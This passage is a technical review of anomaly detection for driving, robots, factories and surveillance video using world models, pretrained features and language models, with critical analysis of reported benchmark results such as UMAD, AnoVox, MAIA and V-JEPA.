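The last step should turn scattered high-scoring pixels into a whole object. Suppose a cow covers 400 pixels with an average score of 0.6, and the road around it covers 40,000 pixels with an average of 0.1. If the cow has its own mask, all of it scores 0.6, including the plain flank that MUVO may have copied well. If the segmentation network merges the cow with the road, both score about 0.105, and the score no longer distinguishes the cow from the road.

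To avoid using labels for this step, Bogdoll and colleagues chose U2Seg, a network that learns to segment from unlabelled images. They compared it with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which learned from labelled masks, and with the simulator's perfect masks.

### Where the improvement came from

The baseline was MNAD, an autoencoder designed for surveillance video, which Bogdoll and colleagues retrained on CARLA images. The table gives selected pixel-level results in percent.

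| Score | Masks | AP | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAD, squared error | none | 6.37 | 89.61 | 61.96 |
| UMAD, squared error | none | 7.03 | 78.49 | 60.68 |
| UMAD, structural similarity | none | 4.72 | 50.87 | 73.02 |
| UMAD, perceptual difference | none | 10.86 | 32.91 | 79.51 |
| UMAD, temporal difference | none | 4.09 | 73.37 | 53.05 |
| UMAD, perceptual difference | U2Seg | 18.88 | 56.74 | 64.77 |
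| UMAD, mixture of four scores | U2Seg | 17.08 | 56.54 | 65.13 |
| UMAD, perceptual difference | SAM | 18.93 | 42.32 | 71.88 |
| UMAD, perceptual difference | perfect | 29.90 | 16.93 | 83.18 |

The paper's headline result is a 36.90% relative reduction in FPR95, from 89.61% with MNAD to 56.54% with the mixture of four scores. With the mixture, the detector still flags more than half of all normal pixels at the FPR95 threshold.

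When both models use squared error, they perform about equally well. UMAD's FPR95 is 11 points lower and its AP is slightly higher, but its AUROC is slightly lower. Bogdoll and colleagues conclude from this comparison that world models are better suited to the task than autoencoders, but such small differences seem like weak evidence for that conclusion.

The choice of image measure mattered much more. Keeping MUVO unchanged but replacing squared error with the perceptual difference cut FPR95 by another 46 points and raised AUROC by 19. This is probably because a blurred hedge differs from a sharp one in thousands of pixels but produces a similar response in an image-recognition network, while a cow and a poor reconstruction of it produce different responses. Since nobody applied the perceptual difference to MNAD's reconstructions, it's unclear how much of this gain requires a world model.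 An autoencoder that takes little compute might have done nearly as well with the same ImageNet network.

Prediction contributed very little. The temporal difference alone had the lowest AP of the five scores and an AUROC close to chance, although its FPR95 was slightly better than that of squared error. Including it in the headline mixture improved FPR95 from 56.76% to 56.54% but reduced AP from 17.70% to 17.08%.

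This is partly to be expected, because static objects are easy to predict once they are in the latent state. The score also has a weakness, because it compares MUVO's earlier predictions with MUVO's own current copy. If the decoder cannot draw a cow, the cow will be missing from both, and they will agree. The timing may also have hurt the results, since Bogdoll reports that MUVO was trained on frames 0.2 seconds apart but tested on one frame per second.

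UMAD did not test ordinary prediction error, which the experiments with reinforcement learning agents support more than any other native score. UMAD's poor result for the temporal difference is therefore weak evidence about whether forecasts can reveal strange objects.

### What the masks did

U2Seg masks raised the AP of the perceptual difference from 10.86% to 18.88% but worsened the other metrics, including FPR95, which rose from 32.91% to 56.74%. The headline configuration uses these masks, so it has a worse FPR95 than the unmasked version, whose FPR95 was 63% below MNAD's.

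The cow example suggests why. A correct mask moves the whole object to the top of the ranking, which raises AP. A mask that merges an object with the road lowers the object's score to the road's level, so a detector that must find 95% of the anomalous pixels needs a threshold low enough to flag much of the road as well. Perfect masks improved all three metrics, which shows how much a better segmentation network could add, but they come from the simulator's ground truth, which isn't available to a real car.

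Bogdoll and colleagues also tried scoring each mask by its highest pixel score instead of its average. AUROC fell below 50% for every combination of scores, perhaps because a large mask, such as a building, almost always contains at least one badly copied pixel. Another variant kept only the highest-scoring mask in each image. It produced the worst results, because the detector ignored the anomaly whenever another object scored higher. MUVO often copied some other object worse than the anomaly, which is discouraging for a warning system.

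### How far the result carries

All the training and test images came from the CARLA simulator. The same software drew the roads, cars and trees in both, which removes most of the differences a detector would face when moving from one real city to another. Some normal scenes may still have been unfamiliar to MUVO, because it was trained in four towns and AnoVox covers eight areas. Bogdoll found that MUVO's image predictions became worse in weather missing from its training data, with every network design he tried.

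MNAD was a weak baseline, partly because it was trained on only 2,725 frames, a hundredth of MUVO's data. Bogdoll and colleagues reduced the set to prevent overfitting, since MNAD's original training set was about that size, but the comparison still mixes the effects of the model and the data. MNAD was also designed to score whole frames from a surveillance camera, not to locate an object from a moving car.

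They tested only one world model and report that its reconstruction quality fluctuated strongly, which affected detection. A better model might improve the results by reconstructing ordinary streets more accurately, but it might also reconstruct the cow more accurately, which would lower the cow's anomaly score.

Picking the best result is also a problem because the full table covers 15 weightings of the scores under six treatments of the masks, all measured on the same 320 images without error bars. The best U2Seg settings differ by only a few tenths of a point, so their order is not meaningful. The gap between squared error and the perceptual difference is far too large to be explained by picking the best of many results, but it comes from only 16 drives.

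In 2024, Bogdoll and colleagues planned to try a newer world model and real recordings. Bogdoll's dissertation, defended in December 2025, still reports the original results with MUVO in CARLA. In it, Bogdoll describes label-free detection as underexplored in driving and highlights only one newer method, which searches lidar data for deliberate attacks rather than strange objects.

The dissertation also tests the detection of odd behaviour, using a separate system called HF2-VADAD. This system finds the vehicles in a video and forecasts how each will look in the next frame from its earlier appearance and motion. In the test, the car ahead brakes harder than any car in the training data. Bogdoll reports an FPR95 of 2.58%, but this overstates how well the system works, because it gives a score of zero to every pixel outside the vehicles it has found, so buildings and hedges can never cause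 a false alarm. HF2-VADAD had its lowest FPR95 on rainy motorways, even though it located vehicles least accurately there, because vehicles it misses can't cause false alarms either. The result is therefore only weak evidence that forecasts are better suited to detecting odd behaviour than odd objects.

### Segmentation networks that have seen outliers

Most camera-based detectors for driving start from a segmentation network that assigns each pixel to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes. The network is trained on images that people have labelled pixel by pixel. The simplest detectors use the network's uncertainty as the anomaly score, because uncertainty should be high for an object that fits none of the classes. However, these networks can also assign a wrong class to an unfamiliar object with high confidence.

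Outlier exposure addresses this directly. During training, engineers add objects from outside the known classes and teach the network to make uncertain predictions about them or mark them as anomalous. These examples can be synthetic. In NFlowJS, which led several road benchmarks when Bogdoll surveyed the field in 2022, a normalizing flow adds artificial patches to ordinary street images. The segmentation network learns to spread its prediction evenly over all classes inside a patch, while the flow learns to make patches just outside the normal data so that the network trains on difficult cases.

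The standard tests for these methods are Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. In 2024, Bogdoll and colleagues described both as saturated, with near-perfect results for supervised detectors that had trained on outliers.

The benchmarks are rather narrow. One part of Fishyscapes consists of Cityscapes photographs with foreign objects pasted in. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one set of unusual road scenes from the internet and another of obstacles on a small number of streets. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) points out that both sets contain only images with anomalies, so they cannot measure how often a detector would raise an alarm on an empty road. Newer benchmarks are harder. Bogdoll reports that every detector tested on Spotting the Unexpected, a collection of real lidar recordings, had difficulty.

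Bogdoll also ran two supervised detectors on AnoVox, after training them on 2,975 labeled frames without outliers. RbA ("Rejected by All") works on camera images. It contains many small classifiers, each specialized in one class, and flags a pixel that all of them reject. REAL works on lidar and learns to reserve its second-highest score for an "unknown" class.

RbA reached an AUROC of 57.3% and REAL 43.3%, and both had an FPR95 of 100%. In one scene with a cow, RbA marked only parts of the animal's outline. REAL's confidence was as high for the cow as for the ground, and it classified most of the cow as a car.

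These failures do not mean that supervised detection is worse than UMAD. To compare camera with lidar, Bogdoll scored the two detectors on half-metre cubes of space, where anomalies are much rarer than among pixels. He notes that their scores on the original sensor data were higher. He also left out the outlier examples that both methods can use. The test suggests that a detector like REAL depends heavily on these examples. Without unknown objects in its training data, it still segmented ordinary objects well but could not usefully identify unknown ones.

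### Detectors built on pretrained features

Factories use a different family of detectors to find scratches and missing parts. An existing image network converts each patch of a picture into a feature vector, and the detector learns which vectors occur in normal pictures. It needs no labels or examples of defects. Genilotti and colleagues tried eight such detectors on AnoVox, using 1,850 frames from 10 scenes. About 15% of the frames contain an anomaly. The table shows five of the detectors, each with the image network that gave it the highest pixel AP. All figures are percentages.

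| Detector | What makes a patch anomalous | Image AUROC | Pixel AUROC | Pixel AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | Distance from stored normal features, after adapting the features to separate normal from abnormal | 96 | 99 | 68 |
| Dinomaly | A decoder trained on normal images fails to reproduce its features | 100 | 99 | 66 |
| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance from the normal features at the same place in the image | 99 | 99 | 46 |
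| FastFlow | Low probability under a normalizing flow fitted to normal features | 100 | 98 | 39 |
| PatchCore | Distance to the nearest stored normal patch | 99 | 89 | 9 |

Deciding whether an image contained an anomaly was nearly solved here, but locating the object was much harder. PatchCore separated normal from anomalous images almost perfectly, but its pixel AP was only 9%. Genilotti and colleagues attribute the low AP to PatchCore's store of patches, which does not record where in the image each patch belongs. Pixel AUROC is not very informative when anomalies are small, since CFA and PaDiM both reach 99% in the table but differ by 22 points in AP.

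The detectors are also practical. A small version of Dinomaly kept the AP of 66% while using 38 megabytes of memory and taking 19 milliseconds per image on an ordinary Intel processor. It failed mainly at bends in the road, where its anomaly maps went wrong, and on small or distant objects, which it tended to miss. Missing distant objects is serious because a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres every second, and it may have no room to brake if the detector recognizes an object only from close by.

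The image-level results may not hold up elsewhere. Genilotti and colleagues do not report whether they kept whole scenes out of training. If normal frames from a drive were in the training set and anomalous frames from the same drive were in the test set, the background would be almost identical and any new object would stand out. They also calculated their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of anomalies caught, at the threshold that worked best on the test images, but a car has to use a threshold chosen in advance.

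The comparison does not include UMAD or any other world model, and it uses different AnoVox frames than Bogdoll and colleagues did. Dinomaly's AP of 66% and UMAD's 10.86% therefore do not show which method is better, because a difference in the share of anomalous pixels could by itself change AP a great deal.

Still, both methods compare features. Dinomaly learns to copy the features of normal images and gives a higher anomaly score where the copy is poor. UMAD's perceptual difference compares features only after MUVO has generated an image. Both results fit Ding and colleagues' finding that the choice of representation can matter more than the model of normality fitted to it.

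### Monitors that use language

A detector can also use what a model has learned from text. Segment Any Anomaly+ starts from a written prompt. One pretrained network draws boxes around the parts of the image that match the words, and SAM turns the boxes into exact masks, without further training. ClipSAM uses CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, to compare the image with text and make a first rough mask.

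Prediction error and feature distance cannot express whether an object is relevant, but language can. An engineer could ask for objects that might block the lane, which would exclude a leaf or an odd-looking shopfront. Language could also help a model use context. A person on a billboard looks like a real person, and a reconstruction may copy the figure accurately, but a model that can describe the scene might recognize that nobody is about to cross the road.

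The drawback is that the prompt must describe the object to be found, at least in general terms. Bogdoll and colleagues object that language, like segmentation classes, limits what counts as normal to what labelled training data cover. The objection is weaker for models trained on very large collections of captioned pictures, because their vocabulary extends far beyond 19 classes. It still applies, though, since a model that has learned the word "mattress" may fail to detect one lying flat on wet asphalt at night.

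CODA-LM, a benchmark that Bogdoll describes, has 9,768 driving scenes with questions and answers. A vision-language model must describe the whole scene, describe particular regions of it, and suggest what the car should do. Good answers would show that the model can interpret a strange object when asked about it, but not how often it would raise a false alarm during a full day of ordinary traffic.

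### Whether to learn normality without labels

One argument for learning without labels is that a fleet records far more than people can label. A supervised network can also recognize only the classes people chose to include. Training on examples of outliers has a similar limit, because it may help a network detect some anomalies but not others. A world model can learn from everything the car records, including lidar and the driver's actions, without a list of classes or hazards.

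AnoVox exposes a difficulty in this argument. Its definition of normality works because engineers control every object in the training drives, which nobody can do for a fleet's recordings. Those recordings are plentiful but not clean, so clean data have to come from a simulator or from people who have checked the recordings for anomalies. Checking takes less work than outlining every object, but it is still labelling.

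UMAD also uses labels. None come from driving, but its best score relies on a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which include many animals and household objects. MUVO with squared error, the part of the system trained only on driving data, did little better than MNAD.

Even a perfect detector of strange objects would miss some dangerous moments. In a separate study in the dissertation, Bogdoll looked for failures of a perception model by comparing two models trained in different ways on the same task. In real driving data, the failures found this way occurred most often in scenes that seemed normal, which a normality model would not be expected to flag.

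For static objects, the evidence so far favours taking features from a network trained on a broad range of images and using unlabelled driving data to define which features are normal. The detectors in *AD4AD* do this without a world model. It is still unclear whether forecasting would improve them, but this could be tested fairly easily. Dinomaly's decoder copies the features of the current frame. A model like DINO-WM could instead predict those features from earlier frames and the car's actions, with the prediction error as the anomaly score. Running both on the same AnoVox drives, with static objects, braking cars and long stretches of ordinary traffic, would show whether prediction improves detection.

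## Tests on real robots, factories and surveillance video

Clean training data are easier to collect from a robot that repeats one task than from traffic. In 2026, several groups tested world models as monitors in such settings, without using a reward. Some used the model's own score to trigger an alarm. Others trained a classifier on the model's features, which requires labelled examples of what goes wrong.

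### A robot that plugs in cables

Ward and colleagues used recordings of a two-armed robot in a data centre. A technician controlled it from more than 7,000 miles away, so the actions came from a person, unlike in the experiments with reinforcement learning agents. The robot had to plug in a cable, and when it failed, it usually dropped the cable. Runs lasted from 18 seconds to 3 minutes.

The monitor builds on the Cosmos Tokenizer, a network that NVIDIA had already trained to compress robot video. It works as follows:

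1. The tokenizer turns images from the gripper cameras into latent maps.
2. A transformer receives a short history of these maps, along with the robot's 52 readings of its own body and the 41 motor and gripper commands.
3. For every entry of the next latent map, it predicts a mean and a standard deviation.
4. The score is either the average standard deviation (predicted uncertainty) or the squared distance between the predicted and the observed map (prediction error).
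5. The monitor smooths the score over 50 steps, takes its maximum over the run and compares that with a threshold.

The predictor has only 569,700 trainable parameters, about a twentieth as many as the other learned detectors in the comparison, because the tokenizer handles most of the visual processing. Ward and colleagues used 83 normal runs for training and validation, leaving 14 normal runs and nine failed ones. In each of 32 rounds, they set the threshold using seven of the 14 normal runs, drawn at random, then tested on the other seven and the nine failures. They used no failure data to train the predictor or set the threshold, and they classified the test runs by the world model's own scores.

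The table gives the share of runs classified correctly, in percent, with the spread over the 32 rounds.

| Score | 7 normal runs | 9 failed runs | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted uncertainty | 87.9 ± 17.0 | 95.1 ± 5.5 | 92.0 ± 6.4 |
| Density under a normalizing flow | 86.8 ± 20.4 | 91.3 ± 6.7 | 89.3 ± 6.8 |
| Latent prediction error | 88.3 ± 17.8 | 87.5 ± 12.3 | 87.9 ± 6.4 |
| Distance to the nearest normal latent vector | 80.7 ± 20.3 | 55.2 ± 21.4 | 66.4 ± 6.1 |
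| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6 ± 20.5 | 45.8 ± 18.6 | 61.0 ± 4.2 |
| Random scores | 55.3 ± 34.9 | 25.7 ± 20.5 | 38.7 ± 6.4 |

### What sixteen test runs can establish

Ward and colleagues set the threshold at the 85% level, meaning that at most 15% of normal runs should raise an alarm. With seven calibration runs, the conformal threshold is the $\lceil 8\times0.85\rceil$-th smallest score, which is the seventh and largest, so a single unusual calibration run can determine it.

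This makes the figures for normal runs nearly uninformative. Because the split is random, a normal test run has a one-in-eight chance of scoring higher than all of seven others, whatever the score measures. The expected accuracy on normal runs is therefore 87.5%, with a spread of about 16 points across all possible splits. The top three rows of the table come very close to this. The random scores fall far below it, although the same reasoning should apply to them, so the actual calculation may have differed in some detail.

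Only nine failed runs are available for comparing the scores. On average, predicted uncertainty caught 8.6 of them, the density score 8.2 and prediction error 7.9. These differences are smaller than one run, so a few different failures could reverse the order. The spreads don't reflect this risk, because they come from redrawing the threshold with the same nine failures. Even if a detector caught all nine, a 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate would extend down to 66%.

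The gap between the world model and the autoencoder is much harder to explain by chance, since the autoencoder caught only about four of the nine failures. This small test supports predicting over copying, but it doesn't show whether uncertainty or error is the better score.

### Why uncertainty might beat error

Ward and colleagues point out that a forecast can match the outcome by chance. Suppose the model predicts the sideways position of a cable plug with a standard deviation of 3 mm. The plug will end up within 1 mm of the predicted mean about a quarter of the time, and the error will then be small even though the uncertainty is high. Chance matters less for the actual score, which averages over a whole latent map and then takes the maximum over a run.

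The best score may depend more on whether failures begin with unusual behaviour or with an unusual response from the world. In the run where the uncertainty climbed before the cable fell, the robot had started to pull out a cable that was already plugged in. Ward and colleagues suspect that the training data contained no such movements and commands. If so, the model's input was unfamiliar before the cable fell, and predicted uncertainty can respond to that directly. With a shove or a slippery floor, the input looks familiar until the outcome arrives, which is why prediction error did better than ensemble disagreement in Khan and Šiljak's tests.

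The same run shows why the monitor needs to use the maximum uncertainty. Once the cable had fallen out of view, the uncertainty returned to its normal level, because an empty gripper is easy to predict. A monitor that used only the current value would stop the alarm while the cable was still on the floor.

Ward and colleagues also ran a larger test in simulation, where a learned policy pushes a blue T-shaped block into a slot. They trained the world model on 1,028 normal runs, then compared 512 new normal runs with 512 runs under each of four changes: an orange block, a green block, half the usual friction and no friction. Predicted uncertainty was generally higher under all four changes. They show this only in histograms, without hit rates or false-alarm rates.

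The test defines a recoloured block as an anomaly, but an operator might not want an alarm for one. Ward and colleagues expect false alarms from harmless changes such as a new background colour. The friction result seems to conflict with that of Khan and Šiljak, whose ensemble disagreed less on a slippery floor. One possible reason is that the policy reacted to the sliding block with unusual commands, which raised the uncertainty.

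### Two normality models for one gauge

Recorded failures can help a monitor decide what to do next. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, trained two world models for Spot, a four-legged robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. They trained one on videos of successful readings and the other on known failures, in which the gauge was hidden, out of view or at a bad angle. The anomalies were glare, shadow and blur, which appeared in neither training set.

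Each model predicts the next latent frame from the current one, without action inputs, and accepts a video if the prediction error stays below a threshold.

| Success model | Failure model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | success |
| rejects | accepts | known failure |
| rejects | rejects | anomaly |
| accepts | accepts | none |

The method classifies each video using the models' prediction errors. It needs labelled failures for training and calibration, but no examples of anomalies. Each model was trained on only 14 videos of about ten seconds. Ho and colleagues set the thresholds with 45 successes and 37 failures, then tested the method on another 45 successes, 37 failures and 53 anomalies. The table gives the share of videos classified correctly.

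| Threshold | Successes | Known failures | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of calibration videos accepted | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| 95% accepted | 76% | 89% | 77% |
| 100% accepted | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Raising a single detector's threshold reduces its false alarms. With two models, raising the thresholds also makes each model accept more of the videos it should reject, until both accept nearly everything and there is no verdict. Under the calibration method, each model should accept about 91% or 92% of its own kind of video at the 90% setting, so the accuracy on successes and known failures is about as high as the thresholds allow.

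That setting was the best of the three on the test videos themselves, so 91% is probably optimistic for a new site. All the videos came from one office and one industrial site within one month.

Reconstruction error identified only 49% of the anomalies at the same setting. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the Cosmos Tokenizer, which NVIDIA trained to reconstruct images, so it left little error even in videos of failures. The copying problem therefore also occurs in real recordings. Mahalanobis distance found every anomaly, but Ho and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the calibration videos. Its reported accuracy of exactly 90% on both successes and failures is also impossible, because 90% of 45 or 37 videos is not a whole number.

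With the 95% threshold, classifications based on prediction error came on average between 1.8 and 3.5 seconds earlier in the video than a human observer's. But on the live robot, one classification took about three minutes, mainly because the data had to travel to models on an outside server. That delay is acceptable for a robot waiting for a gauge reading but would be too long for most moving machines.

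### Was the part fitted?

In a factory, the action can be an instruction on a work plan. Hollmer and Fischer (2026), in *Assembly-JEPA*, check steps in the wiring and fitting of electrical control cabinets. Their model encodes a photograph taken before a step, predicts the latent representation after it from the name of the step, and compares this with the photograph taken afterwards:

$$d=1-\cos\big(\hat z_{\text{after}},\,z_{\text{after}}\big).$$

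A high $d$ suggests that somebody skipped the step or did a different one. The score $d$ is a prediction error that uses an angle instead of a squared distance, so mistakes are detected from the model's own error. Training requires the name of each step but no examples of mistakes.

Hollmer and Fischer started from LeWorldModel, the compact JEPA of Maes and colleagues. Without changes, it reached an AUROC of 50.02% on their validation data, which is guessing. LeWorldModel summarizes a whole image in one vector, and a single new part may barely move that vector. They therefore made four changes:

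- the encoder gives a separate vector for each patch of the image;
- the model looks only at the area where the two images differ most;
- an additional training objective makes the encoder's output reveal which step took place;
- the predictor aims at the strongest features in that area, so that it gains nothing by copying the many patches that stayed the same.

The AUROC rose to 88.5% in validation and 86.9% on a cabinet the model had never seen. A ready-made world model may therefore fail completely at a fine-grained task that its architecture can handle with only moderate changes.

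The test is easier than one on a factory floor would be. All 16,200 image pairs are computer renderings of ten cabinets, and the camera doesn't move within a pair. For a skipped step, Hollmer and Fischer used the "before" image again as the "after" image. Subtracting one image from the other would immediately reveal the skipped step, but two real photographs always differ a little. They noticed a related shortcut in their own model. When the images were identical, the model had no changed area to analyze and used a default area, which made skipped steps easy to detect. In a harder version that kept the correct area, the AUROC for skipped steps was 81.3%. The tests included no crooked, damaged or loose parts.

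### Jams, and the value of labels

Video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing, so a plug that has jammed in its socket may look just like one that is sliding in. In *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their world model readings from a force sensor in the robot arm's wrist, along with video and the planned actions. They recorded 2,852 runs of 18 tasks, such as inserting plugs, pressing buttons, wiping surfaces and opening drawers. Something went wrong, at least briefly, in 1,817 of these runs, and annotators marked the frames where it did.

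Qiao and colleagues trained the world model only on normal runs to predict the next 50 steps of video and force, or about 1.7 seconds. They then froze it, ran it on normal and anomalous recordings, and trained a classifier on its predictions and internal features. The classifier decides whether there is an anomaly and needs frame-by-frame labels for training, so the method as a whole does not learn from normal runs alone.

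On the 13 tasks used in training, balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of abnormal and normal windows classified correctly, was 76.5%, where guessing gives 50%. On five new tasks it was 61.5% without further training and 71.0% after training on ten additional labelled runs per task. The same kind of density score that had classified 89.3% of the cable runs correctly reached 61.9% on the familiar tasks and 50.4% on the new ones. Ward and colleagues classify each cable run once, after it ends, and most of their failures end with a cable on the floor, whereas Qiao and colleagues make a new prediction every few steps, before the anomaly starts, and much of what they count as abnormal corrects itself.

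The force readings contributed more than the planned actions. With video alone, balanced accuracy on familiar tasks was 68.9%. Adding the planned actions lowered it to 66.5%, and adding the force readings as well raised it to 76.5%.

The classifier gave a lasting warning before only 46% of anomalies on familiar tasks. The median warning came 28 steps ahead, or a little under a second. Such a short warning can still help a robot that has other actions to choose from. In a test on the real arm, a policy proposed eight action sequences at a time and the system carried out the one with the lowest predicted risk. Success rose from 52.6% to 61.5% over 540 attempts with each method. Wiping improved by 20 points, but plug insertion did not improve.

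Qiao and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, raising an alarm when the measured force diverges from the predicted force. This method would need no anomaly labels, but it could not warn before the two diverged. Their results therefore show that a world model's features help a trained classifier, but not how much the classifier improves on using the world model's prediction error alone.

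### Crime on surveillance cameras

Fixed cameras take no actions, so a monitor has to rely on the video alone. In *Latent Clarity*, Ibn Samad (2026) used V-JEPA 2 without retraining it and trained a second network, with 490 million parameters, to translate V-JEPA 2's features into a language model's representation of a written description. The training set was 7,819 one-second clips from UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos of normal scenes and 13 kinds of crime and accident. A clip's anomaly score depends on how closely its translated features match descriptions of various events, with more dangerous events weighted more heavily.

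The method learns from labelled examples of the anomalies it is meant to find, and its decisions come from the trained translation. It reached an AUROC of 89.9% on 1,150 new clips, but only 62.8% on 290 full-length videos, where it had to pick out the anomalous frames. Other methods, trained only with a label for each whole video, reach up to 88%. The method worked best for explosions (79.5%) and road accidents (78.8%), and was worse than guessing for shoplifting (40.0%) and burglary (41.2%). Ibn Samad attributes these poor results partly to captions that describe only motion.

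V-JEPA 2's own prediction error played a minor part. In tests of early warning, the system named an event only if the error was more than two standard deviations above a calm baseline. The error exceeded this threshold in 19% of the videos when the event began and 22% two seconds earlier, but in none three or five seconds earlier, which looks like a clean separation between calm and danger.

The result may come from arithmetic instead. The baseline uses only the windows three and five seconds before the event. If Ibn Samad computed it separately for each video, it rests on two numbers, neither of which can lie more than one standard deviation from their mean. The gate could then never open in the calm period. For a third number drawn from the same bell curve, it would open by chance about 18% or 23% of the time, depending on the formula for the standard deviation. The observed rates lie in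 that range, so they may contain no information about the events. The baseline also requires the event's start time in advance, which a working camera system does not have.

A classifier trained on a world model's features may learn to recognize places rather than events. Without the gate, the system named the right kind of event in about a third of the videos, compared with the 7% expected from guessing, but it was just as accurate five seconds before the event as at its start. Ibn Samad concludes that it was recognizing the place. For example, it could associate a petrol station with robbery whether or not one was under way. A similar classifier in a car might learn that junctions are dangerous without detecting what is happening at them.

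### Forecasts that turn a miss into a grasp

All these monitors assume that the world model predicts normal events well enough for abnormal ones to stand out. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video world models, tests such predictions directly. It uses recordings of robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model receives the first image and the complete list of recorded actions, and the benchmark compares the generated video with what really happened. About 40% of the attempts by people or by robots under their control failed.

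In Duan and colleagues' main example, the gripper misses a piece of fruit but the model shows the gripper picking it up. They do not count how often this happens, but they score how well the predicted outcomes match the real ones. On one robot, five models scored between 51 and 73 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds and between 33 and 60 over full recordings of about two minutes. The models followed the robot much better than the object it was handling. Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's video model, scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the position of the object.

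*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models generate false successes. Yang and colleagues altered actions so that the robot should fail, for example by loosening its grip or releasing an object too early, and asked people whether the generated video still showed success. In a pilot with four models, the rate ranged from 15% to 50% in the results table, although the text gives 62% for a model listed at 36% in the table. Yang and colleagues call this tendency optimism bias. They attribute it to robot datasets consisting mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model can learn to expect success from the scene and give too little weight to the action.

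Similar errors appear when a policy acts inside the generated world. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) moved objects slightly, to positions where a robot policy starts to fail. In one of their two simulators, 95% of the models' responses understated how much the policy's success rate changed.

For somebody who wants to test a policy in a simulated world, this is a serious defect. For a monitor that compares the forecast with reality, it can be an advantage:

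| Forecast | Reality | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Grasp | low |
| Grasp | Miss | high: correct alarm |
| Miss | Miss | low: missed failure |
| Miss | Grasp | high: false alarm |

The third row is the most important because the model receives the robot's actual commands. If these move the gripper past the fruit, a perfectly accurate model will correctly predict an empty gripper, so the error will be close to zero even though the task fails. A model that always predicts success would give a large error. The two uses therefore need different training data. Duan and colleagues included failures, which made up about a fifth of the attempts in the training set for their main robot, so that models could learn what bad actions lead to. Training data for a monitor based on prediction error should exclude failures, as Ward and colleagues' data did.

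The advantage is smaller in practice because a monitor usually predicts only one step ahead and then receives the next real frame. When the gripper closes on nothing, the error rises, but it falls again once the empty gripper is part of the input for the next forecast. Comparing reality with a forecast made several seconds earlier would keep the error high for longer, but long forecasts also go wrong in normal runs, so the threshold would have to be higher to avoid false alarms.

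Poor prediction of objects is a bigger problem. Suppose that the usual error is the same across the image, that the fruit covers 1% of it, and that a miss makes the error there ten times as large. The average error then rises by only 9%, and a change in lighting could easily raise it as much. Scoring the area around the gripper separately would help, but normal errors may be large there too, because these models predict that area worst. A threshold calibrated on normal runs would then be high in the same area where the failure has to be detected.

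False forecasts of success also make early warning difficult, because a system that searches the predicted video for a dropped object will find nothing if the model has predicted a successful grasp. MAIA partly avoids this problem by training its classifier on the world model's forecasts for runs that actually go wrong. The classifier can learn from any sign of failure in those forecasts, even if the predicted video looks normal. Predicted uncertainty could also help, since a model may forecast a grasp and still assign a wide distribution to what comes next. *WorldOracle* scores only the generated videos, so it does not show whether large video models are uncertain when they wrongly predict a grasp.

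## What prediction error responds to in controlled video experiments

The robot tests rarely show what causes a high prediction error. When a cable drops, the gripper moves oddly, the picture changes and an object ends up in an unexpected place, all at about the same time. In simulated video, researchers can change one of these and keep the rest fixed.

### Possible and impossible twins

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them two scenes that match except that one is physically impossible. In one scene, for instance, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, and in the other it never reappears. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists take this as a sign that the scene violated an expectation. Researchers now apply this violation-of-expectation design to video models, measuring prediction error instead of looking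 time.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied it to V-JEPA, a JEPA that Meta trained to predict the latent representations of hidden parts of ordinary videos. The model predicts the latent representation of the next $M$ frames from the previous $C$ frames. The score $S_t$ is the latent prediction error, computed with absolute instead of squared differences. They averaged $S_t$ over each video and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher average, so guessing would get 50% of pairs correct.

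The largest V-JEPA model was correct on 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated scenes in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. It reached 66% on GRASP, a larger simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real video. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. A smaller V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still got more than 70% of IntPhys pairs right on every property.

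The results varied widely by property. On GRASP, a medium-sized V-JEPA scored 98% for support (an object pushed off a platform should fall), compared with 58% for untrained networks. It did not significantly outperform them on solidity, collisions or constant colour. Untrained networks should score 50% if the videos in each pair differ only in their physics, so the 58% suggests that the videos may differ in other ways too. Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of context frames that gave the best result for each property, so these figures are closer to V-JEPA's best performance than to what a user could count on.

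Maes and colleagues ran a similar test on LeWorldModel in three simulated environments. They compared ordinary runs with runs in which an object suddenly either jumped to a random place or changed colour. The jumps raised prediction error significantly in all three environments. The colour changes raised it less, and not significantly. They conclude that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

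### What happens without the twin

A monitor on a robot or in a car records only one version of events. Garrido and colleagues also tested this harder case, using the prediction error on a single video to judge whether the video is impossible. The table gives results for the largest V-JEPA on the private IntPhys test set, which has 3,600 videos per property. The first column is the percentage of pairs judged correctly, and the others are AUROCs, also in percent.

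| Property | Pairs, average error | Single videos, average error | Single videos, highest error | People, single videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects do not vanish | 99.7 | 62 | 81 | 76 |
| Shapes stay the same | 100 | 61 | 78 | 74 |
| Objects do not jump | 99.9 | 63 | 70 | 62 |

With a twin for comparison, the average error is almost perfect. Without one, it is not much better than guessing. The reason is that scenes differ in how hard they are to predict. In the smaller public set, making an object vanish or appear raised the average error by 0.0078, while the averages for possible videos had a standard deviation of 0.0157 and those for impossible videos 0.012. If both groups follow bell curves, the AUROC should be

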